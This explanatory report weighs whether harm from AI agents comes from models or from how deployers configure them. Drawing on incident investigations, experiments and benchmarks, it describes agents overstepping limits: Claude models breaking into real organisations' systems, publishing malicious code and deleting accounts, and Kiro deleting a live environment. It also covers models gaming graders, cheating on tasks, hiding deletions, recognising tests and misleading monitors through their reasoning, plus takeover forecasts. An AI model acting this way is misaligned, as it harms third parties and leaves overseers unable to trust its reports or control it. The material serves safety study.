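# AI agents: whether regulation can address unintended consequences or the main risk lies in how people configure and deploy them

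## AI agents, their settings and what the two sides claim

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans how to carry out a task, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats the process, with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers, and individuals use them for everyday chores. Some agents have caused harm. Some people blame the technology and argue that the models have harmful tendencies wherever they are used. Others blame the organisations that give agents too much access and too little supervision. This disagreement bears only indirectly on regulation, because identifying the cause of a harm does not settle who should prevent similar ones.

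### How an agent works

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, finds that the parcel came six days ago, checks the returns policy and asks for a photograph. When the photograph arrives, the agent submits the refund to the payment system, which returns an error because the customer's card has expired. The agent then offers store credit. The model generates each step in response to the result of the previous one, rather than following a script written by the shop.

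*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and it does the planning. Reid and colleagues use "planning" to mean producing output that people associate with planning, and they do not imply human-like understanding or intent. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model. It can also include checkpoints where the agent waits for a person's approval. The scaffold is further software that connects the model to particular tools, in this case the order database, the email account and the payment system.

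The loop lets an agent recover from an expired card, but it also makes the agent hard to check in advance, because the shop cannot list every possible sequence of steps. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is consistent success. Language models are often unreliable because they lose track of long tasks and small changes in wording can alter what they do. An agent that handles the kettle complaint properly on Monday may mishandle a nearly identical one on Tuesday, and the money will be gone before anyone notices.

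### The choices and the people who make them

The configuration of an agent is the set of choices that fix what it may do in a given setting. For the refund agent, the shop has to decide on:

- instructions, such as the returns policy and the grounds for refusing a claim;
- tools, since an agent without a payment tool can only recommend a refund;
- permissions, meaning the accounts, data and actions the agent can reach (one customer's orders or the whole database, payments up to $50 or of any size);
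- isolation, or how far the shop walls the agent off from its other systems, so that a mistake over a kettle cannot reach the payroll;
- approvals, meaning which actions wait for a person;
- monitoring, which covers what the shop records, who reads the records and how soon.

A misconfiguration is a configuration that differs from what the people responsible intended or believed. Suppose a manager wants no customer to receive more than $50 without approval, but an engineer applies the limit to each payment instead of each customer. The agent can now send one customer ten payments of $50. Comparing the settings with the manager's intention would reveal this mistake. If the manager had removed the limit on purpose because approvals were slow, the choice might be reckless, but it would not be a misconfiguration, and the same comparison would not detect it.

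The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. The developer is the company that trained the model, known in European Union law as the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Often a separate system provider builds the model into a product, such as a ready-made refund agent. The user is whoever gives the agent its requests, here the customer with the kettle. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis of the EU's AI Act, that agents widen the gaps in information between developer, system provider and deployer. In this example, the developer has never seen the shop's returns policy, and the shop knows almost nothing about how the model was trained.

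One company can fill several of these roles. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude found suppliers for the drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. Months later Anthropic tried again with better models and oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, and the results in its offices improved substantially. The same system then ran at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

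Either side could cite this episode as evidence. Performance collapsed when the same system was put in a new setting, which suggests that the setting matters a great deal. But the weakness for persuasive customers had already appeared in the first trial, and it persisted at the newspaper. The improvement between the two does not help to decide the matter, because Anthropic changed the models and the oversight at the same time.

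### Effects beyond the first

The first-order effect of a choice is its direct result. Second-order effects come from how people or other agents respond to that result. Third-order effects are changes to an institution, market or profession once many such responses add up.

If the shop stops requiring approval for refunds under $50, the first-order effect is that customers get their money within minutes, a few of them wrongly. There are then two second-order effects. False claims rise as word spreads that a photograph of any cracked kettle is enough to get a refund, and the employees who used to review claims move to other work and get worse at spotting suspicious ones. If hundreds of shops make the same choice, there may be third-order effects. Retailers may shorten the return period for everyone, including honest customers, and there may be fewer jobs in which people learn to judge claims.

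Such effects are hard to foresee from the technology alone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the social effects of a powerful technology emerge from complex interactions between the technology and people. Their examples include AI companions, whose spread surprised most observers. In the shop's case, neither testing the model nor inspecting the settings on the first day would have revealed the rise in false claims, because it began only once customers had learned how the agent behaved.

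### The organisational view

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is the best-known statement of the organisational view. It starts with phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write any such email would also have to refuse ordinary ones. Whether an output is harmful therefore depends on context that the model often lacks, so the main defences have to be outside the model, for example in email filters.

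The same argument applies to the refund agent. The model receives a polite message and a photograph. It could tell from the shop's records whether this is the same person's fourth claim in a week, under a fourth name, but only the shop can decide whether to let the agent check them. The shop also decides how much a mistaken payment can cost.

Narayanan and Kapoor widened the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI will probably go on becoming more capable, but they think people can control how much power that capability gives a system, meaning how much of the world it can affect. Engineers already know many ways to limit that power. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access that its task requires. Circuit breakers halt operations when some measure passes a safe threshold. Designers can also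 make actions reversible, so that a wrong refund can be recovered. Narayanan and Kapoor do not recommend that a person approve every action, because they expect that person either to start approving actions without scrutiny or to lose out to a faster and less safe competitor.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations rarely hand over consequential decisions to a system that has not proved itself on lesser ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would soon be taken out of use. They therefore give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents and expect market forces to provide enough incentive in many cases. They add that "safety regulation should fill any gaps", so their focus on organisations is compatible with regulation.

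Narayanan and Kapoor say that their 2024 essay is mainly about misuse. They think its argument applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. The argument is therefore weaker for a refund agent that goes wrong without anyone misusing it. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the place of use, so a blanket statement either way is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about control in the 2025 essay also depends on the assumption that AI systems will not become meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against the intentions of its developer or user with disastrous results, a speculative risk, meaning that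 nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero.

### The technological view

The opposing case begins with training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. The grader may be a person or a program, but either way the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies on people's ratings, made this a theme of a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports the warning that training gives AI an incentive to score highly rather than help people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

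Suppose the grader counted a refund case as solved whenever the customer stopped writing. Customers stop writing after a fair decision, but they also stop if the agent pays everyone or falsely assures them that the money is on its way. The shop would therefore see a high rate of solved cases even if the agent handled them badly.

A model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developer's intention behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, present a way to distinguish the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both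 copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A copy of OpenAI's o3 model from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For a copy from earlier in the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model's honesty depend more on what the grader supposedly rewarded. The researchers saw a similar upward trend on average across 14 coding evaluations, although its strength varied.

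These were intermediate versions from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, and shops could not buy them. The result is therefore limited evidence about finished products. However, Højmark and colleagues doubt that safety training reliably removes the tendency. They argue that a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences earns full marks, so the training process has nothing to penalise. They support this argument mostly with reasoning, and have less measurement for it than for the rise during training.

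Testing before release might expose such tendencies, but it has become less dependable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano told his Toronto audience that systems already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator seems to be looking for. If developers struggle to detect a model's tendencies, a shop that can only change settings is very unlikely to detect them. The shop also cannot retrain the model, and it cannot expect to buy a flawless one. The same expert review found that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, as Inside Privacy's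 *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* notes.

Christiano's fear goes far beyond refunds. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", by which he means AI systems that pursue their own goals and that people can no longer stop. He puts the chance at roughly 50% if development continues at full speed. In *Paul Christiano*, he told Patel (2026) that over the coming year the risk looks more like 10% than 1%, and that the chance of superintelligence, AI far better than humans at almost everything, is one in three. If he is right about that, the condition behind Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism does not hold.

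These numbers are one expert's judgement. The o3 experiment supports the mechanism that worries Christiano but does not show that it leads to a takeover. The claim that matters to the shop is the weaker one that a deployer can receive a model with a harmful tendency and have no way to detect it. This claim does not depend on a forecast about superintelligence.

### Cause and remedy

Both views are about where harm comes from. Who should act and whether the law should require it are separate questions, and people hold every combination of answers.

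| | Remedy by law | Remedy by voluntary action |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in the model | The EU AI Act obliges developers of models with "systemic risk" to identify and reduce that risk, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. | Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025, by the count of Bengio and colleagues. |
| Cause in the organisation | Cruise, a self-driving car company that Narayanan and Kapoor describe as aggressive in deployment, lost its licence. | The shop limits its agent to $50 per customer and has an employee approve anything larger. |

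Arguments about AI tend to skip the lower left cell. Much safety law exists because organisations ran dangerous operations badly, so the fact that a company set up its agent badly doesn't by itself mean the law should leave the company to fix the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor mention fire safety in garment factories and worker safety in meatpacking, where the hazards came largely from how owners ran the workplaces. Whether a particular risk from agents calls for a rule depends on its cause and on other factors, such as whether the company itself suffers the consequences of its carelessness.

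Someone other than the party at fault may also be best placed to fix the problem. A system provider could ship the refund agent with a low default payment limit, which would contain the damage whether it came from a model that tends to placate customers or a shop that never checked the settings.

The law can act before or after harm happens. A safety rule is a legal requirement that applies beforehand, while liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that has already happened. A rule that capped automatic refunds would apply whatever the source of the error. A claim for compensation generally requires someone to work out whether the developer, the system provider or the shop caused the loss, which can be difficult with an agent.

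## Finding out what caused an agent incident

To find out whether a model or its settings caused a loss, investigators usually reconstruct the sequence of events, list the conditions without which the harm would not have happened, and then change those conditions one at a time to see what difference each makes. Two incidents show why the last step matters. Amazon blamed one on misconfigured access controls and offered no test of that explanation. Anthropic at first blamed the other mainly on a misconfigured test environment, but changed its mind after running experiments.

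### Several conditions, each of them necessary

Suppose the engineer's mistake with the $50 limit has let the shop's refund agent pay one customer $500, in ten payments, for kettles that worked.

Investigators first establish what the agent received and what it did, in order. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), they need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The logs should include the chain of thought, the text a model generates while it works towards a decision. Public databases of AI incidents seldom contain such material, because companies contribute voluntarily and tend to hold back anything sensitive. Even where the law requires a company to report an incident, outsiders may learn little beyond the outcome, such as that money went missing.

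The next step is to list the conditions that led to the loss. The customer lied, the model accepted ten photographs of the same kettle, the limit applied to each payment rather than each customer, and nobody read the agent's records until the evening. If any one of these had been different, the shop would have lost much less than $500. None was enough to cause the full loss by itself, so no single condition can be called "the" cause.

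Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an agent incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are choices in training and design that make an agent prone to a failure. Contextual factors are features of the task, such as an unclear request, excessive access to tools or a web page containing hostile instructions. Together these produce cognitive errors, which are flaws in what the agent observes, understands, decides or does. The cognitive error is usually the most visible part of an incident.

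This scheme does not exactly match the division between the technological and organisational views. For example, Ezell and colleagues count the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every use of an agent, as a system factor, although a company can rewrite it in minutes. They accept that the categories blur and advise analysts to put each factor in whichever category helps them find a remedy.

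Unlike air crash investigators, people investigating an agent incident can often rerun it with one thing changed. They take the record up to a chosen point, edit a line, and let the model continue from there. They do this many times because the same model may respond differently to the same text, so the result is how often the behavior occurs rather than a yes or no.

Suppose, for example, that 8 of 100 replays end in the $500 loss. None do when the limit is corrected, and one does when the limit stays the same but the model is more sceptical. Correcting the limit therefore prevents eight losses and changing the model prevents seven. These add up to more than eight because the two remedies overlap. For the same reason, nobody can divide the blame between the model and the settings into percentages that add up to 100.

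Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. If the shop's instructions tell the agent to accept every claim under $50, a more sceptical model may still pay. If the model is credulous, better instructions may not help either. If both problems are present, investigators would have to change the model and the instructions together to find the cause. Ezell and colleagues describe a case in which a combination seems to have mattered. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company concluded that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have caused the problem together.

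The psychologist James Reason explained in *Human Error* (1990) why it is a mistake to stop an inquiry at the engineer who misapplied the limit, as many would. He separated active errors, made by people at the controls and felt immediately, from latent errors, which designers and managers make earlier and which can go unnoticed for years. In the shop, the latent errors might be a settings page with no explanation of what the limit applies to, and a manager's failure to ask anyone to test it. Reprimanding the engineer would leave both in place for the next one.

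Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that where an investigation stops is partly arbitrary. Every event has earlier causes, and investigators tend to stop at one that looks familiar or that they already know how to correct, and "human error" is both. Aviation investigators guard against this with a classification that starts with the unsafe act, then covers the conditions around it, the supervision and the organisation. Ezell and colleagues recommend this classification as a model.

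Investigators can stop too early if they blame only the AI, since somebody chose the model and gave it a payment tool. They can also stop too early if they blame a misconfiguration without asking why the agent used its excess access as it did. Amazon and Anthropic both gave misconfiguration as their first explanation.

### The interruption at Amazon

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the events, that an AI agent had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, in December 2025. According to the report, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system, and Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in.

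Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second such event entirely false.

These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its statement, Amazon does not mention Kiro or deny that an agent made the change. It argues that a misconfigured role (the set of permissions given to a person or program) could have had the same result with any developer tool or with manual work.

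Amazon's argument is probably right as far as it goes. An agent cannot delete a system it has no access to, so the permissions were a necessary condition. But the argument does not rule out that the agent's behaviour was another. A person with the same role would have been able to delete the environment but might not have done it, because deleting a live system to repair it is a drastic step that an engineer might well hesitate to take.

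A fair test would be to give the same task many times to Kiro and to engineers working without an agent, in copies of the environment with the same misconfigured role. If the engineers deleted the environment about as often as Kiro did, Amazon would be right that the AI made no difference. If Kiro deleted it in one attempt out of twenty and the engineers never did, then Kiro's behaviour was a cause along with the misconfigured role. Amazon's statement does not describe such a comparison, and outsiders cannot make one without the wording of the task, the details of the role and the log of what Kiro did.

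After the interruption, Amazon introduced safeguards including mandatory peer review for production access, which requires a second person to approve access to the systems customers rely on. This would help against both a careless engineer and a rash agent, so Amazon's choice of remedy is not evidence for its diagnosis. The change does suggest a latent condition of the kind Reason described, because such access apparently did not always need a second person's approval before.

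The *Financial Times* also reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. A target like that could contribute to an incident if engineers hand an agent jobs they would otherwise have done themselves, or give it broad permissions to save time. There is no public evidence that either happened here. An investigator would have to ask the engineers why they used Kiro for this job, and find out who had set up the role and why.

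### Claude models outside their test environments

The second case is much better documented. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find hidden information. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look. In the incident that OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier, the models broke out of a sealed environment.

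Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Here is an outline of the four.

- Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to reach a security company's live database.
- Opus 4.7, in four runs of one exercise, mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name. In the most aggressive run it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
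- An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It looked for a replacement, broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped after recognising the name of a real company.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command did not work, and it then entered an outside organisation's system.

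In July Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had received false information about their surroundings and had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in their chains of thought. On this reading, their mistake was arguably reasonable. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both operational security and the models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September, withdrew the July reading and said Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

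The September assessment found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its assignment or tried to hide what it did.

The remedy for an incident depends on its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code meant to monitor it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a person approves them should be enough. If it acted deliberately, it will find a way round the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection. The Claude models fall between these two cases, so Anthropic needed experiments to find out what would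 have stopped them.

### Testing the model's own explanation

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet. It showed each tool result from the incident, without the surrounding history, to a separate copy of the model. These copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address the question in the rest. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but something about its situation at the time led it not to.

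Anthropic tested whether the harm depended on the model's belief that it was in a simulation. The researchers returned to the moment before Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the malicious software, edited the preceding text to make the systems look more obviously real or more obviously fake, and let the model continue for five rounds of reasoning and action. With evidence that the systems were real, the model noted that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays in every version.

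This result counts heavily against the July explanation. If the false belief had caused the behaviour, weakening it should have changed what the model did. Strong evidence against the belief did not stop Mythos 5. But when the researchers added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

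Questioning the model gave similar results. Soon after it settled on its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect the real world. By the time it published the software, it almost never did. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tools' output contained some indication that the environment was real. But these tools can invent things, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

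A chain of thought may therefore be an inaccurate record of an incident, and it can mislead software as well as people. When Anthropic ran the transcript through one of its automated monitors, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning in the transcript described everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

Replays also show that a single run in which a model behaves well is poor evidence about its tendencies. The most reassuring part of the July account was Anthropic's observation that its most recent model, the internal research model, stopped of its own accord when it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, for up to ten further actions each time, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. It might still have stopped later. If every stretch of ten actions brought an independent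 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 300 actions about 82% of the time. If its decisions depended on one another, it might never stop, and Anthropic does not know which is the case.

### Holding the model fixed and changing the setting

In another set of replays, Anthropic inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The effect depended on how recently the reminder had appeared.

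| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder at all | 0% |

The model was the same throughout, so the difference between 0% and 90% comes from the setting. The original prompts lacked a clear instruction, and the harm depended on that absence. But the decline from 90% to 40% over three turns is a property of the model. Anthropic calls this momentum, meaning that the model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction it has received. In the actual incident, Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, so one sentence at the beginning might not have held it back for long. The replays do not test this directly because they start in the middle of the run.

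A different change had a strong effect on the internal research model. Anthropic rewrote its instructions to say that it could end the task, without penalty, if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. In replays from the point where the model found that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. In replays from later in the run, when it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. The incident with Opus 4.6 fits this pattern. It tried to abandon its task as soon as it recognised that the target was out of reach, tried seven more times afterwards, and continued only because the mechanism for ending the task was broken.

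Opus 4.7's behaviour depended mainly on authorisation. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed it had agreed to take part. In unedited replays, the model engaged with the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed an established business left the figure at 67%, as expected if the model already believed the company was real. A notice on the company's system saying access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was reading rather than altering anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

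Opus 4.7 had not recognised on its own that it lacked permission. In replays of key moments, its reasoning mentioned ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time. Yet when the researchers asked who had granted permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, the model said every time that it did not. The practical lesson for deployers is to put prohibitions in writing, which takes little effort. But the result also shows a weakness in the model, since a careful human tester would have asked before touching the company's data.

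The last change to the setting added the safeguards the tests had left out. The filters Anthropic uses in its released models to block hacking would have stopped all three main incidents. A more general safeguard, which checks each of a coding agent's actions before it takes effect, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like a normal exercise. Ordinary customers have protections that these tests lacked, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often such harm would occur in everyday use.

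### Holding the setting fixed and changing the model

To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with the same basic defect as the originals, which was that the agent could succeed only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and the other five models ranged from 12% to 39%. With the defect held constant, using any other model instead of Mythos 5 more than halved the rate of severely harmful runs, but no model reduced it to zero.

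The newer models did not do better everywhere. Anthropic had them take over from the original models at critical points in the real transcripts. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time it took over after Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but it almost always went ahead when the internal research model had begun to attack unrelated systems. In a separate simulation of ordinary programming work, Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape its environment most often, in 70% of runs, although it had been among the better-behaved models in the security exercise. Mythos 5 tried in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. A company therefore cannot rely on a single safety ranking of models, because the order depends partly on the task.

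In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security test in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. Such behaviour requires internet access, but that access does not have to result from a misconfiguration.

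AISI then reran its test in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results. These findings are important support for Anthropic's revised diagnosis because they come from another organisation and a different test.

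### Where the model's tendency came from

Ending an investigation at "the model was reckless" would repeat the mistake that Reason and Leveson warned about. Anthropic therefore looked for the origins of the tendency in training. It found milder forms of biased reasoning in about 2% to 4% of training episodes, such as reasoning that a shortcut was acceptable because the tests would not detect it. They did not become more common as training went on, so training did not obviously reward them. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

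It did find a decision that had probably made matters worse. Anthropic had developed a few training exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic released that version, which did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the variation the company was used to seeing.

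Anthropic now considers this a mistake. It later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of such exercises. It scored biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The average was about 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the copy with the extra exercises. The wider set differed from the one Anthropic had dropped, so the experiment does not measure the exact effect of the original decision, but it does show that Anthropic could have produced a less biased model.

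This complicates the argument between the technological and organisational views. To a deployer, the recklessness of Mythos 5 is a technological risk, because it comes with the model and no deployer can train it away. But it also depended partly on how people at the developer chose between usability and caution. An organisation therefore contributed to each of the two conditions for the harm, although the deployer could have addressed only one.

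A different party would also have to fix each condition. Anthropic and Irregular could both have checked the connection, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. It adds that a model should still behave acceptably when other protections fail, and only the developer can make it do so. AISI (2026) says testers also have a duty to build test environments that prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Either remedy would have stopped most of the damage, so failing to apply one does not excuse failing to apply the other.

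### How far to trust the findings

Whenever a model took severely harmful action in the simulated exercises, its reasoning had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. The harm rates may therefore overstate what the models would do to real systems. The automated tester that ran the exercises was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In the original incidents, the models gave the same justification and were wrong, which supports this advice.

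Awareness of being tested could also explain why newer models look better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from models recognising an evaluation. If models are recognising the evaluation, a lower rate of harm in a simulation would be less reassuring.

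The replays of real transcripts also have weaknesses. They begin after the model has started to misbehave, and another model has to invent the outside world's responses. AI graders classified most of the results, and Anthropic's staff could not check all of them by hand. Grading errors matter less for comparisons than for single figures, provided the grader makes similar errors in both conditions. The contrast between 90% and 0% for the scope reminder is therefore more reliable than the statement that Mythos 5 does severe harm in 82% of runs.

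Anthropic was also investigating its own product. Its conclusions became less flattering as it learned more, which counts in its favour, but it chose the experiments and decided what to publish. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had called for independent investigations into the causes of serious incidents. Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with a possible extension.

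METR does not appear to have published the results of its own investigation by early December 2026. Its October paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on a report that Anthropic had written, and it cannot confirm or refute the findings about the incidents. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing. The closest thing to an outside check is therefore AISI's study of a different incident.

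## Comparing models and settings across many deployments

Replays like Anthropic's can show what caused one incident, but not whether models or settings cause most of the harm from agents, because people investigate only a small and unusual selection of incidents. Suppose nine out of ten shops that lost money to a refund agent had set the payment limit wrongly, but so had nine out of ten shops that lost nothing. The wrong limit would not explain why only some shops lost money, even if no loss could have happened without it.

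A general claim therefore requires knowing how often harm occurs with different models in the same setting, and with the same model in different settings. Researchers have measured both in tests. The evidence on agents in everyday use is much weaker, consisting mainly of incident reports and surveys.

### The same tasks with different models

The widest comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan gave 20 models the same 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent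 that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Every model faced the same scenarios, so this is good evidence that some models cheat far more readily than others. A company that chooses a model more prone to cheating takes on more risk than a competitor that uses the same settings with a less prone one. The result for GPT-6.2 Astra also suggests that frequent cheating is avoidable.

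Most buyers, however, are choosing between models that differ by less than the best and worst do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a company cannot be sure how the leading models rank. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than the leaders, but Faisal reports that they were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it will read, such as a web page.

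The scenarios also have to give an agent an opportunity to cheat. A shop's refund agent might meet such an opportunity in one case out of ten or one out of ten thousand, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often this happens. A score of 62.8% therefore doesn't mean that most everyday runs will go wrong.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch that "you want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default". Deployers can change the default, though, and other researchers have measured the effects of doing so.

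### The same model with different settings

OpenAI reported one such change in November 2026, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests, its new models had more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The improvement came from the setting, but OpenAI was well placed to make it because it had trained the models, measured the weakness and built the product. A business that buys a model from another company may not know which instructions it needs.

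There is more evidence on systems in which several agents work together. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes 14 types of failure in three categories, which people identified by reading long logs from these systems. The April 2025 version used just over 200 logs, and the October version used 1,642.

| Category | Examples | Share, April | Share, October |
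|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task specification, repeating finished steps, not knowing when to stop | 42% | 44% |
| Coordination between agents | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input | 37% | 32% |
| Checking the result | Stopping too early, checking badly or not at all | 21% | 24% |

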